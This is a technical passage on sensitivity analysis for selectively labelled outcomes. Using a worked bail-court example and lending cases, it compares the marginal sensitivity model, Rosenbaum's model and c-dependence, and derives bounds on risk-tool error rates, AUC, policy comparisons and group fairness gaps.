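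In an appendix to the later version of their paper, Rambachan and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to both outcomes, but their Proposition D.1 uses only the result for Y* = 1. It correctly states that the marginal sensitivity model implies ratio limits of 1/Λ and Λ. An interval based on those limits is therefore valid, but it can be wider than necessary. In the example, it ends at 31.0% instead of 29.0%. The second part of the proposition starts from ratio limits, which restrict the odds of selection among people who would fail, but not in the same way among people who would not.

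The omission hardly matters for most lending data, because at a default rate of 2% the second upper limit is the tighter one only when Λ exceeds 49. At a failure rate of 40%, it is tighter once Λ exceeds 1.5.

### Rosenbaum's model

Rosenbaum's model, which dates from 1987, compares people who would fail directly with people who would not. Researchers usually write its parameter as Γ, the same letter as the ratio limit. To keep the two apart, call it θ. The model requires that the odds of selection in one group be at most θ times the odds in the other. After Bayes' rule, the overall odds cancel and an odds ratio for the outcome remains:

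1/θ ≤ [μ₁/(1 − μ₁)] ÷ [μ₀/(1 − μ₀)] ≤ θ

Solving for the unseen rate gives

μ₁ / [μ₁ + θ(1 − μ₁)] ≤ μ₀ ≤ θμ₁ / [1 − μ₁ + θμ₁]

With θ = 2, detained low-risk defendants would fail between 5.3% and 18.2% of the time, and detained high-risk ones between 25.0% and 57.1%. The overall outcome rate is between 18.5% and 26.2%.

For a given parameter value, Rosenbaum's model is the stronger assumption. The overall odds of selection lie between the odds for the two groups, so if those are within a factor of θ of each other, each is also within a factor of θ of the overall odds. Rosenbaum's model therefore implies the marginal sensitivity model with Λ = θ. The reverse does not hold, because one group's odds can be above the overall odds and the other's below, so the two can differ by a factor of up to Λ². For example, Λ = 2 allows a 70% failure rate among detained high-risk defendants, although the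 odds of release for the two groups, 0.57 and 2, differ by a factor of 3.5.

Rambachan and colleagues also derive ratio limits from Rosenbaum's model, again 1/θ and θ. These limits are also valid but less precise than those from Proposition D.1, raising the upper bound from 26.2% to 31.0%.

### c-dependence and tilting models

Masten and Poirier's c-dependence limits the change in the probability of selection rather than in its odds. Knowing the outcome can move that probability up or down by at most c. With c = 0.1, judges must have released between 40% and 60% of the high-risk defendants who would fail to appear, and between 40% and 60% of those who would appear. In the low-risk stratum, both ranges are 73% to 93%. The outcome rate is then between 18.7% and 26.8%.

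A change of 10 percentage points is easy to picture, but its effect depends heavily on the selection rate. Suppose a bank funds 10% of the applicants with the same features and 2% of those loans default. With c = 0.1, up to 51% of all applicants with those features could default.

Rambachan and colleagues show that a band of ±C on the difference δ(x) is equivalent to c-dependence with

c(x) = C × π₁(x) × π₀(x) ÷ min(μ*(x), 1 − μ*(x))

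This value differs between strata and depends on μ*(x), which the analyst is trying to find. Suppose detained defendants would fail at a rate 10 percentage points higher than released ones in both strata. Judges would then have released 71.4% of the low-risk defendants who would fail, 11.9 points below that stratum's overall release rate. In the high-risk stratum, the gap would be 5.6 points. The same value of c therefore corresponds to different bands on the difference in outcomes in the two strata.

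A tilting model specifies the unseen outcome distribution exactly. In a common form, the analyst multiplies the recorded probability of each outcome y by exp(γ × s(y)), where s is a chosen function, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. For a yes-or-no outcome with s(y) = y, this multiplies the odds of failure by exp(γ). A γ of 0.69 doubles the odds and gives a single outcome rate of 26.2%, which is the upper end of Rosenbaum's interval with θ = 2.

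Rambachan and colleagues object that analysts rarely know enough to choose an exact tilt and tend to report only a few. The objection is weaker for the overall rate of a yes-or-no outcome, because an analyst who reports every γ from −0.69 to 0.69 recovers Rosenbaum's whole interval. But using the same γ in every stratum excludes cases in which judges detained the riskier people in one stratum and the safer people in the other. Researchers have also analysed bail data with Bayesian methods, which replace the fixed limit on the strength of hidden selection with a probability distribution.

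### The same number under three assumptions

The table gives the outcome rate in the running example when Γ, Λ and θ all take the same value. The ratio limits are that value and its reciprocal, with the rate capped at 100%.

| Parameter | Ratio limits | Marginal sensitivity model | Rosenbaum's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 19.0% to 26.5% | 19.0% to 26.5% | 19.8% to 24.4% |
| 2 | 17.5% to 31.0% | 17.5% to 29.0% | 18.5% to 26.2% |
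| 3 | 16.0% to 36.0% | 16.0% to 32.0% | 17.0% to 28.8% |

The first two columns match at Λ = 1.5 because the threshold 1/(1 + Λ) then equals the high-risk failure rate of 40%, but they differ at higher values of Λ.

An analyst has to convert a value from one model before using it in another. In this court, a value of 2 in Rosenbaum's model gives the same upper bound as an upper ratio limit of about 1.47. For a value of 2 in the marginal sensitivity model, the equivalent limit is about 1.78. At a value of 2, the claim that fewer than 28% of defendants would fail to appear holds under Rosenbaum's model but not under the other two. These conversions apply only to this court, because they depend on its failure rates and the numbers detained. The choice of model makes little difference for loans, because defaults are rare.

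All three intervals also allow every stratum to be at its limit at once. Kallus and Zhou limit this by adding an overall budget for how far the true selection probabilities can depart from the nominal ones. A budget can narrow the interval, but the analyst must then justify a second number.

### What Dorn and Guo established about sharpness

For a yes-or-no outcome, the bounds from Bayes' rule are sharp, because any μ₀ between them is consistent with both the records and the limit on selection odds. Outcomes with many possible values, such as the amount a lender loses, are harder to bound. Dorn and Guo derived sharp bounds for the general case and showed that an influential 2019 method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya gives intervals that are too wide, however much data the analyst has.

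Both methods weight each selected person by one divided by their selection probability. Under selection on observables, each released low-risk defendant represents 600/500 = 1.2 people and each released high-risk defendant represents 2. With Λ = 2, the weights range from 1.1 to 1.4 in the low-risk stratum and from 1.5 to 3 in the high-risk stratum. The earlier method allows any weights in these ranges, so it finds the highest possible failure rate by giving failures the largest weights and appearances the smallest. In the running example, this gives 310 weighted failures among 985 weighted people, or 31.5%.

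Those weights are inconsistent with the court's records. In the high-risk stratum they add up to 420 people (240 failures and 180 appearances), but the court had only 400 high-risk defendants. If the weights must add up to 400, appearances account for at least 180, so there are at most 220 failures. Adding the 70 failures in the low-risk stratum gives 290, or 29.0%, the same upper bound as before. The earlier method gives a lower bound of 15.0% instead of 17.5%.

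The unnecessary width can be much larger. In Dorn and Guo's example, the treatment group contains half of the people at every value of a single recorded feature, and the outcome equals that feature plus random noise. With Λ = 2, the sharp bounds on the average outcome under treatment are about −0.27 and 0.27, however much the feature varies. The earlier interval widens as the feature varies more, and it extends to at least 0.85 on each side of zero when the feature's standard deviation is three times that of the noise.

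The weights must reproduce the population average of every function of the recorded features, which is an infinite number of requirements. Tan identified these requirements but judged it intractable to impose them all. Dorn and Guo proved that one is enough for each bound. For the upper bound, the weights need only reproduce the population average of one function, the Λ/(1 + Λ) quantile of recorded outcomes among selected people with the same features. With a yes-or-no outcome, that quantile is 1 if μ₁ exceeds 1/(1 + Λ) and 0 otherwise, which is the same threshold that came from Bayes' rule. In the running example, the single requirement is that the high-risk weights add up to 400.

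Their bound formulas cover yes-or-no outcomes, but the statistical guarantees for their estimation method assume a continuous outcome, though they conjecture that the method could be adapted. A court or lender can avoid the problem by using the Bayes' rule limits, which require only μ₁(x) and π₁(x).

Whether bounds are sharp can affect a decision. Dorn and Guo point out that when a conclusion fails at a small Λ, the cause may be overly wide bounds rather than hidden selection. Suppose the court wants to know whether more than 30% of its defendants could fail to appear if Λ is 2. The bounds from Proposition D.1 allow for that, but the sharp bounds rule it out.

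### One name for two assumptions

*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) develops bounds on how much a proposed decision rule would improve on existing decisions. Its main text correctly defines the marginal sensitivity model as a limit on the ratio between two odds of selection. The formal statement in the appendix seems to contain a misprint, because it multiplies the two odds instead of dividing one by the other. Under selection on observables the ratio should equal 1, but for the low-risk stratum, where both odds are 5, the printed formula gives 25.

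Their calculations then use only the limits μ₁/Λ and Λμ₁, which they take from the 2022 version of the central paper. In the simulations named after the marginal sensitivity model, they generate each unseen outcome rate by multiplying the recorded rate by a number between 1/Λ and Λ. These simulations therefore test limits on the ratio of outcome rates, and the generated rates can violate Tan's model when the recorded rate is high.

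Despite the mislabelling, the paper's bounds are valid but conservative under Tan's model. In simulated data, Guerdan and colleagues find that a difference in true positive rates between two decision rules holds up to Λ = 2.3. Because ratio limits are the weaker assumption, the difference also holds under Tan's model at 2.3, and possibly beyond. Reading a breakdown value from Tan's model as a ratio limit is a more serious mistake, because the conclusion may then look more robust than it is. Comparing published values therefore requires checking the formula behind each interval, since the model's name can be misleading.

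### Reasoning about outcomes or about decisions

Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit differences in outcomes. They argue that when judges, doctors or managers made the past decisions, it may be hard to say how unrecorded information affected their choices and easier to say how far outcomes might differ. Lenders already forecast and audit default rates, so a lender can at least discuss whether rejected applicants would default twice as often as similar funded ones. A limit on selection odds is especially awkward in lending because it has to cover both the bank's offer and the applicant's acceptance.

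One reason to place assumptions on how decisions were made is that an analyst often knows what decision makers saw that the database lacks. Kallus and Zhou note that insurance claims data omit medical histories and notes on how ill a patient was, which can drive a doctor's choice of treatment. Decisions are also recorded for every defendant, so an analyst can measure how strongly each recorded feature predicts release among all defendants, not only the released ones.

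But knowing how decisions are made does not guarantee a good estimate of hidden selection. Kallus and Zhou describe the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone replacement therapy in a parallel observational study and clinical trial. The observational data suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the trial, researchers stopped treatment early because the disease had become dangerously more common among the treated women.

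For yes-or-no outcomes, Bayes' rule reduces this disagreement to which question people can answer more reliably. Rambachan and colleagues present their approach as a complement to the others and want analysts to have several models to choose from. For bail and credit, the outcome ratio has a practical advantage because evidence from outside the records, such as how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders, usually comes as outcome rates.

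Even then, it is useful to check what the chosen limit implies about judges' decisions. In the high-risk stratum, an outcome ratio of 2 implies that judges released one-third of the defendants who would fail and three-quarters of those who would appear. They would have had to separate the two groups this well using only information missing from the records. A ratio of 2.5 implies that judges detained no one in that stratum who would have come to court. An analyst who finds that hard to believe has a reason to choose a lower limit.

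## Bounds on a tool's error rates

The overall outcome rate depends only on how many detained defendants would fail to appear. A tool's error rates also depend on which defendants they are, because each failure is a success for the tool if it flagged that person and an error if it did not. The tool in the running example scores low-risk defendants at 10% and high-risk ones at 40%, and it flags the high-risk stratum. Write a for the number of the 100 detained low-risk defendants who would fail after release, and b for the number of the 200 detained high-risk defendants who would. Ratio limits of 1/2 and 2 in each stratum put a between 5 and 20 and b between 40 and 160. The whole court then divides as follows:

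| | Would fail | Would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (400) | 80 + b | 320 − b |
| Not flagged (600) | 50 + a | 550 − a |

### Measures with a known denominator

The tool flags 400 of the 1,000 defendants, or 40%, whatever a and b are. The court can calculate this share without knowing any outcomes because the tool scores everyone.

Accuracy, squared error, calibration and precision do need outcomes, but each is an average over a group whose size the court knows. Rambachan and colleagues write all such measures in one form:

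Performance = average of [β₀(x) + β₁(x) × Y*]

A person with features x contributes β₀(x) if they would appear and β₀(x) + β₁(x) if they would fail. The analyst knows both functions, since they depend only on the recorded features and the score. The analyst gets the upper bound by setting the unseen outcome rate to its upper limit wherever β₁(x) is positive and to its lower limit wherever β₁(x) is negative. Reversing these choices gives the lower bound. Each value of x can be handled separately, because the choice at one value does not affect the best choice at another.

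For accuracy, the share of defendants the tool classifies correctly, β₁ is 1 for flagged defendants and −1 for the rest. The number of correct classifications is (80 + b) + (550 − a), or 630 + b − a. It is largest when b is 160 and a is 5, and smallest when b is 40 and a is 20, so accuracy lies between 65.0% and 78.5%.

Precision is (80 + b)/400, which runs from 30.0% to 60.0%. In this example, precision is also the calibration check for the score of 40%, so we cannot tell from the records whether that score is too high or too low. The outcome rate among defendants with a score of 10% is (50 + a)/600, or 9.2% to 11.7%. This interval is much narrower because judges released most of these defendants and few of those released failed.

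Squared error is the average of (s − Y*)², where s is the score. Since Y* is 0 or 1, (s − Y*)² equals s² + (1 − 2s) × Y*, so β₁ is 1 − 2s. An additional failure increases the error when the score is below 50% and reduces it when the score is above 50%. Both scores in the example are below 50%, so squared error ranges from 0.138 if few of the detained would fail to 0.174 if many would.

Therefore, no single set of hidden outcomes is worst for every measure of a tool's performance. Squared error is highest when a is 20 and b is 160, but accuracy is then 77.0%, close to its maximum. An analyst who finds the hidden outcomes that are worst for one measure and uses them to calculate the other measures will not get valid bounds on those other measures.

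### True and false positive rates

True and false positive rates are harder to bound because the denominator is also unknown:

True positive rate = (80 + b) / (130 + a + b)

False positive rate = (320 − b) / (870 − a − b)

The true positive rate rises with each additional failure among the detained high-risk defendants, which adds one to both its numerator and denominator, and falls with each additional failure among the detained low-risk defendants, which adds one only to the denominator. The rate is therefore highest when b is largest and a is smallest, at 240/295 (81.4%), and lowest when b is smallest and a is largest, at 120/190 (63.2%). By similar reasoning, the false positive rate lies between 160/705 (22.7%) and 280/810 (34.6%).

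These extremes put the two strata at opposite ratio limits, whereas the extremes of the overall outcome rate put both at the same limit. An analyst who varied one common ratio from 1/2 to 2 would report a true positive rate of 68.6% to 77.4%, an interval about half as wide as the correct one. The true positive rate can reach 81.4% only if judges detained the safer people in the low-risk stratum and the riskier people in the high-risk stratum. An analyst who can argue that judges did not, on average, detain the safer people in either stratum can raise the lower ratio limit to 1, which puts the true positive rate between 69.6% and 80.0%.

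| Measure | Released defendants only | Selection on observables | Ratio limits of 1/2 and 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 28.6% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Accuracy | 75.7% | 70.0% | 65.0% to 78.5% | 53.0% to 83.0% |
| Squared error | 0.133 | 0.150 | 0.138 to 0.174 | 0.126 to 0.246 |
| Precision | 40.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% to 60.0% | 20.0% to 70.0% |
| True positive rate | 61.5% | 72.7% | 63.2% to 81.4% | 34.8% to 84.8% |
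| False positive rate | 21.1% | 30.8% | 22.7% to 34.6% | 17.9% to 41.6% |

The true and false positive rates among released defendants, 61.5% and 21.1%, both fall outside the intervals for the whole court. The tool flagged most of the detained defendants. Even with b at 40 and a at 20, it would have flagged two-thirds of those who would fail, so including them raises the true positive rate above 61.5%. The false positive rate rises for a similar reason. If the lower ratio limit is the reciprocal of the upper one, the intervals include the released-only rates only when the upper limit reaches about 2.24 for the true positive rate and 2.18 for the false positive rate. An organisation that reports error rates from released defendants is therefore making a strong assumption about the detained, perhaps without realising it.

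### The linear-fractional program and the cut-off rule

With two strata, an analyst can find the extremes by inspection. With many sets of features, Rambachan and colleagues express the search as a linear-fractional program, an optimisation problem that divides one linear expression by another and has linear constraints. For the true positive rate, the program chooses the difference δ(x) between unselected and selected outcome rates to maximise or minimise

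average of [F(x) × (μ₁(x) + π₀(x) × δ(x))] ÷ average of [μ₁(x) + π₀(x) × δ(x)]

Here F(x) is 1 if the tool flags people with features x and 0 otherwise, and δ(x) must stay within the band the analyst has set.

A change of variables that Charnes and Cooper published in 1962 removes the division. In the example, let V = 1/(130 + a + b), A = aV and B = bV. The true positive rate becomes 80V + B, and the analyst maximises it subject to

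- 130V + A + B = 1
- 5V ≤ A ≤ 20V
- 40V ≤ B ≤ 160V

Every expression is now linear, so standard software can solve the problem. The solution has V = 1/295, which gives 240/295 again. The new form also shows that the interval has no gaps, so the bounds are sharp. Any weighted average of the solutions for the two extremes satisfies the same constraints, and varying the weights gives every value in between.

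Rambachan and colleagues also prove that an average among people who would fail is largest when the unseen risk is set to its upper limit for people above some cut-off and to its lower limit for people below it. When the average is a true positive rate, the people above the cut-off are those the tool flags.

The cut-off is less obvious for the generalised true positive rate, the average score among people who would fail. Suppose a more detailed tool splits the high-risk stratum into two bands of 200 defendants each, one scored 30% and the other 50%. Judges released 100 people in each band, and 30 failed in the first and 50 in the second, so the stratum's totals are unchanged. Under the same ratio limits, between 15 and 60 of the detained defendants in the first band would fail, and between 25 and 100 of those in the second.

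The average score among people who would fail is at most 37.6%, reached when the 50% band is at its upper limit and the 30% band and low-risk stratum are at their lower limits. Moving the 30% band to its upper limit would reduce the average to 36.4%, because it would add people who score below the average. The cut-off between groups set at their upper limits and those set at their lower limits is the maximum average itself, since adding people raises an average only if they score above it. With any number of score bands, an analyst can sort them by score and try each possible cut-off, without testing every combination of limits.

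### Why limits on a whole ROC curve may not be attainable

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold for flagging people changes. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person who would fail has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who would not, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

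At any threshold, the highest true positive rate and the lowest false positive rate occur together, because both require as many failures as possible among flagged cases and as few as possible among the rest. In the original example, the tool could have a true positive rate of 81.4% with a false positive rate of 22.7%, but not with one of 34.6%, although each figure lies within its own interval.

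With the more detailed tool, a court could set the threshold to flag only the 50% band, or to flag the 30% and 50% bands together. The tool performs best at the first threshold when the 30% band has as few failures as possible, and at the second when it has as many as possible. The following table assumes 5 failures among the detained low-risk defendants and 100 among those in the 50% band, which is the most favourable case for the tool at both thresholds.

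| Detained defendants in the 30% band who would fail | True and false positive rates, flagging the 50% band | True and false positive rates, flagging both bands | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60.0% and 6.7% | 78.0% and 27.3% | 0.809 |
| 60 | 50.8% and 7.1% | 81.4% and 22.7% | 0.822 |
| Best at each threshold separately | 60.0% and 6.7% | 81.4% and 22.7% | 0.834 |

No single set of hidden outcomes could produce the curve in the last row, because it assumes two different numbers of failures, 15 and 60, among the same 100 people. Under the assumptions, the AUC can be as low as 0.662 or as high as 0.822, but drawing the least favourable curve threshold by threshold gives 0.647. Limits drawn this way are valid for the AUC but can be wider than necessary. Rambachan and colleagues draw ROC limits for an Australian bank's credit score at each threshold and calculate the AUC of each limiting curve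 by adding up trapezoids, so their AUC intervals may also be wider than necessary.

Exact AUC bounds require a different calculation from the linear-fractional program. AUC is a ratio over pairs of people, one who would fail to appear and one who would appear. The number of pairs is the number of failures multiplied by the number of appearances, so the calculation multiplies unknowns together and is no longer linear-fractional.

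Tail loss avoids this conflict. *Hidden Tails* derives sharp bounds on conditional value-at-risk, the average loss among a chosen share of the worst-predicted cases, under a limit on the odds ratio for outcomes. The calculation also uses a cut-off, but it applies to the size of the loss, and moving it never changes which of a person's two possible outcomes causes the larger loss. The same hidden outcome rates are therefore the least favourable at every cut-off, so the bounds are attainable.

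The same approach works with ratio limits. In the original example, with squared error as the loss, the average loss over the worst-predicted 10% of defendants lies between 0.608 and 0.675. Those 100 people include every low-risk defendant who would fail, at a loss of 0.81 each, and the rest are high-risk defendants who would fail, at 0.36 each. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty only about the low-risk stratum, which contributes very little to the uncertainty about the overall outcome rate.

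### Estimates that replace the interval

Some researchers find such intervals too wide and estimate a single figure or a probability distribution instead. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, consider classifiers whose test data lack some outcomes, as when a bank learns of some frauds later than others. They first calculate an optimistic bound by assuming that every missing outcome agrees with the classifier, and a pessimistic bound by assuming that every missing outcome disagrees. In the running example, these are the worst-case bounds on the true positive rate, 84.8% and 34.8% respectively. In tests with 10% to 30% of outcomes missing, they judged bounds of this kind too loose to be useful.

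Their alternative is multiple imputation, which gives each missing outcome a probability, draws all the missing outcomes at random many times and recalculates the measure after each draw. They prove that the results approximately follow a normal distribution, and report that the distribution's location and shape are generally correct even when missingness depends on the outcome.

The result depends on the probabilities used for the draws. If an analyst draws outcomes for detained defendants at the recorded rates of 10% and 40%, about 95% of the draws will give a true positive rate between 70% and 75%. This range is much narrower than 63.2% to 81.4% because the draws vary only by chance, with the unseen outcome rates taken as known. Dervovic and Cashmore take the probabilities from a calibrated model, but under selective labels an analyst cannot check from the records whether a model is calibrated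 for unselected people.

Diagnostic medicine has the same problem when doctors confirm the disease status of only some patients. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) uses the established term "verification bias" for the resulting error. The corrections it discusses assume that, given the recorded information, verification does not depend on the disease. *Receiver operating characteristic curve analysis with non-ignorable missing disease status* (2024) drops that assumption and models how verification depends on the disease. For a cognitive test in Alzheimer's data, the model gives an AUC of 0.791 (95% confidence interval 0.779 to 0.803), compared with 0.614 in what appears to be an analysis of verified patients alone. The interval accounts for sampling error if the model is right, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.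 A weighting method applied to the same data gave 0.744, which is below that interval.

### Comparing two decision policies

A court considering a tool often wants to know whether the tool would make fewer errors than some alternative. Suppose the court compares flagging the high-risk stratum with flagging nobody, and counts both missed failures and unnecessary flags as errors. Per 1,000 defendants, flagging the stratum produces 370 + a − b errors, or 215 to 350, and flagging nobody produces 130 + a + b, or 175 to 310. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives a difference of −95 to +175.

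That range is too wide because it combines different hidden outcomes for the same people. The lower end uses a b of 160 for both policies, but it sets a to 5 for the first policy and to 20 for the second. Subtracting the formulas before looking for the extremes gives

Difference in errors = 240 − 2b

This difference ranges from −80 to +160. The unknown a cancels because neither policy flags low-risk defendants, so both make the same errors on them. Flagging the stratum produces fewer errors only if b exceeds 120, which means an outcome ratio above 1.5 in that stratum. If the lower ratio limit is always the reciprocal of the upper one, the conclusion that flagging produces more errors holds up to an upper limit of 1.5. Subtracting separate intervals for the two policies would instead give this conclusion a breakdown value of about 1.45.

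Guerdan and colleagues develop this idea for comparisons between a proposed policy and the decisions people already make. The gain can then be much larger, because the records lack outcomes for exactly the people the existing policy turned away, and the proposed policy may turn many of them away too. In the running example, the judges made 430 − a − b errors, counting the 130 released defendants who failed and the detained ones who would have appeared, for a total between 250 and 385. A court that detained everyone the tool flagged would make between 215 and 350 errors. Subtracting the judges' interval from the court's gives a difference of −170 to +100.

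The direct comparison gives a different picture:

Tool's errors − judges' errors = −60 + 2a

The 200 detained high-risk defendants do not affect the comparison because the judges and the tool both detain them. The tool would therefore make between 20 and 50 fewer errors per 1,000 defendants, and this advantage disappears only if the outcome ratio in the low-risk stratum reaches 3. However, the comparison weights an unnecessary detention and a missed court date equally, and the tool would detain 400 people, while the judges detained 300.

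A theorem by Guerdan and colleagues links the gain to the uncertainty about people whom both policies turn away. For accuracy, the interval narrows by at least twice the width of that uncertainty. In the example, b has a range of 120, so the interval must narrow by at least 240 errors. It narrows by exactly that amount, from 270 to 30.

For a true positive rate, the cancellation is only partial. Among defendants who would fail, the share detained would be (80 + b)/(130 + a + b) under the tool and was (a + b)/(130 + a + b) under the judges. The difference is (80 − a)/(130 + a + b), so b drops out of the numerator but remains in the denominator. The tool's advantage lies between 19.4 and 42.9 percentage points. Subtracting the separate intervals would give a wider range, from 5.1 to 55.6 points.

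The direct method gives no improvement for the failure rate among people each policy releases. The records show the outcomes of everyone the judges released, so the people whom both policies release add no uncertainty to cancel. The judges' rate is 18.6%, the tool's is between 9.2% and 11.7%, and subtracting the two already gives the narrowest possible interval. Guerdan and colleagues call this measure positive predictive value because they treat release as the positive decision.

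The method was tested on simulated data with known outcomes, using 20,000 cases in each of 20 trials. The direct intervals were narrower than those obtained by subtracting separate intervals for every measure except positive predictive value. In small samples, the wider subtracted intervals contained the true difference more often because they left more room for estimation error. A further simulation set the ratio limit at 1.4 and varied the true ratio. The direct intervals contained the true difference only when the true ratio was within that limit. In these simulations, the direct intervals also supported a difference in true positive rates up to a ratio limit of 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the subtracted intervals.

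Guerdan and colleagues also applied the method to a programme for patients with complex health needs, using a synthetic version of about 48,000 patient records. Doctors had decided whom to enrol with help from a risk score. The proposed policy would instead enrol patients whose predicted costs exceeded a threshold. Doctors had enrolled only about 1% of patients, too few for useful intervals without strong assumptions, so the researchers kept all 452 enrolled patients and sampled 2,000 of the others. This raised the enrolment rate in the sample to about 18%.

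With a ratio limit of 1.2, the direct intervals indicated that the proposed policy would do worse on negative predictive value, the share of correct decisions among patients a policy leaves out. These intervals excluded zero for the whole sample and every subgroup except White patients under 65. The subtracted intervals excluded zero only for patients aged 65 and over. The direct method also found a higher expected cost for the proposed policy when missing a patient who needed the programme was weighted ten times as heavily as enrolling one who did not. The researchers do not present these results as a judgement of the real policies, because the data are synthetic and the resampling removed most of the people with unseen outcomes, who had made the original intervals so wide.

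The method assumes that the proposed policy uses only recorded features. If the policy also used unrecorded information, as it would if judges could override the tool, the intervals would tend to be uninformative.

Cancellation also requires the two policies to agree about some of the people with unseen outcomes. *Hidden Tails* gives an example in which they never agree. One tool predicts that nobody will fail and another that everybody will. The records cover a quarter of the population, and half of those people failed, so each tool is wrong about half of the recorded cases. If nobody in the other three-quarters would fail, the error rate among the worst-predicted half of the population is 25% for the first tool and 100% for the second. If all of them would fail, the figures are reversed. The records therefore cannot show which tool is better without an assumption about the unseen outcomes.

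## Bounds on differences between groups

Courts and lenders that adopt a risk tool often have to show how it treats different groups, such as defendants of different races or applicants with different incomes. Past decision makers may have been stricter with one group and may have had different private information about each. The size of a gap between groups, and even its direction, can therefore depend on what the analyst assumes about people whose outcomes were not observed.

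### Which fairness criteria need the missing outcomes

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires a tool to flag the same share of each group. A court can check it exactly because the tool scores everyone. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* leaves this criterion out of its analysis for that reason.

Most other criteria involve outcomes. Equalised odds requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Equality of opportunity requires only that people who would have a good outcome have the same chance of a favourable decision in every group, which for bail means equal false positive rates. Calibration within groups requires a given score to correspond to the same outcome rate in each group. Rambachan and colleagues add "bounded group loss", which limits a tool's average loss, such as its squared error, in every group.

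To show how the missing outcomes affect these criteria, we treat the 1,000 defendants in the running example as group A and add another 1,000 invented defendants as group B.

| Group B | Defendants | Released | Failed to appear after release | μ₁ | Detained, outcome unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk stratum | 500 | 300 | 30 | 10% | 200 |
| High-risk stratum | 500 | 150 | 60 | 40% | 350 |
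| All | 1,000 | 450 | 90 | 20.0% | 550 |

In both groups, 10% of released low-risk defendants and 40% of released high-risk defendants fail, so the tool's scores look equally well calibrated. But a larger share of group B is in the high-risk stratum, and judges released 60% of its low-risk defendants and 30% of its high-risk defendants, compared with 83% and 50% in group A.

The tool flags the high-risk stratum, which is 50% of group B and 40% of group A. This gap of 10 percentage points is certain because it does not depend on what the detained defendants would have done.

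### The gap in false positive rates

Write c for the number of the 200 detained low-risk defendants in group B who would fail after release, and d for the number of the 350 detained high-risk ones. Then

False positive rate in group B = (440 − d) / (910 − c − d)

Under selection on observables, c is 20 and d is 140, so the rate is 300/750, or 40.0%. The rate in group A is 30.8%, so the gap is 9.2 points. Among released defendants alone, the rates are 25.0% and 21.1%, a gap of only 3.9 points.

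With ratio limits of 1/2 and 2, c lies between 10 and 40 and d between 70 and 280. Group B's false positive rate is therefore between 160/620 (25.8%) and 370/800 (46.3%), while Group A's is between 22.7% and 34.6%. If the unseen ratios may differ by group, the gap (B minus A) runs from −8.8 to +23.6 percentage points, so the court cannot tell which group has the higher rate.

### Shared and group-specific ratios

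The lower end of that range requires hidden selection to work in opposite directions in the two groups. Detained high-risk defendants would have to be twice as likely to fail as released ones in group B, but only half as likely in group A. For low-risk defendants, the pattern would have to be reversed.

An analyst who finds this implausible could assume that the outcome ratio in each stratum is the same for both groups. With a ratio of r_L in the low-risk stratum and r_H in the high-risk stratum, the two rates are

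Group A: (320 − 80r_H) / (870 − 10r_L − 80r_H)

Group B: (440 − 140r_H) / (910 − 20r_L − 140r_H)

If the groups share their ratios, the gap runs from +3.1 points, when r_H is 2 and r_L is 1/2, to +11.7 points, when r_H is 1/2 and r_L is 2. Group B must then have the higher false positive rate, a conclusion that does not follow from the same records and ratio limits if the ratios can differ between groups.

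| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap in points, ratios may differ | Gap in points, shared ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 40.0% | 50.0% | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| False positive rate | 22.7% to 34.6% | 25.8% to 46.3% | −8.8 to +23.6 | +3.1 to +11.7 |
| True positive rate | 63.2% to 81.4% | 65.0% to 89.5% | −16.4 to +26.3 | +1.8 to +8.9 |
| Precision | 30.0% to 60.0% | 26.0% to 68.0% | −34.0 to +38.0 | −4.0 to +8.0 |

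Assuming that both groups share the same ratios is not enough to determine which group has the higher precision. The gap is 8 × (r_H − 1) percentage points, which is zero only if detained high-risk defendants would fail at the same rate as released ones. Judges detained 70% of high-risk defendants in group B and 50% in group A, so the same unobserved difference between detained and released defendants has more effect on group B's outcome rate. A score of 40% can therefore be equally accurate for both groups among released defendants but understate the risk more for group B.

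The argument for shared ratios is that the same judges decided both groups' cases with the same kinds of unrecorded information. But judges may interpret that information differently depending on the defendant's group. Money bail could also produce different ratios. If more people in one group stay in jail because they cannot pay, that group's detained defendants will include more who would have come to court.

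The ratios can differ because judges are stricter with one group, even if they treat both groups' information identically. Suppose judges can privately see each high-risk defendant's chance of failing, and these chances are spread evenly from 0% to 80% in both groups. If judges release the safest half of one group, on average 20% of the released defendants fail and 60% of the detained would fail, a ratio of 3. If they release only the safest 30% of the other group, the averages are 12% and 52%, a ratio of 4.3.

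In that scenario, the stricter group's released defendants also fail less often. In the running example, judges were stricter with group B, yet its released defendants fail as often as group A's. Perhaps group B's high-risk defendants are riskier to begin with, or judges were worse at telling them apart. Or the judges' private information may have been of little use for either group. The first two explanations give the analyst reason to doubt that the ratios are equal.

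The analyst can also choose an assumption between these two, that the groups' ratios differ by at most a given factor. If all ratios lie between 1/2 and 2 and the groups' ratios in each stratum are within a factor of 1.2 of each other, group B still has the higher false positive rate. With a factor of 1.25, the gap can fall to −0.3 points, so the conclusion is assured only if the groups' ratios differ little.

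### When subtracting intervals is sharp

When the ratios may differ by group, subtracting one group's interval from the other's gives sharp bounds on the difference. The groups contain different people, so a and b (the detained defendants in group A's low-risk and high-risk strata who would fail) place no restriction on c and d, and so any rate in group A's interval can occur with any rate in group B's. The earlier comparison of two policies was different because both policies' error rates depended on the same unknown outcomes.

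Shared ratios link the groups in a similar way, so subtracting one group's bounds from the other's gives bounds that are too wide. The correct bounds are also harder to find, because the extremes need not occur at the ratio limits. For example, the gap in true positive rates is largest, at +8.9 points, when r_L is 1/2 and r_H is about 1.05. Trying only the four combinations of limits would give a maximum of 8.1 points. With two strata, a grid search over both ratios is enough to find the true maximum.

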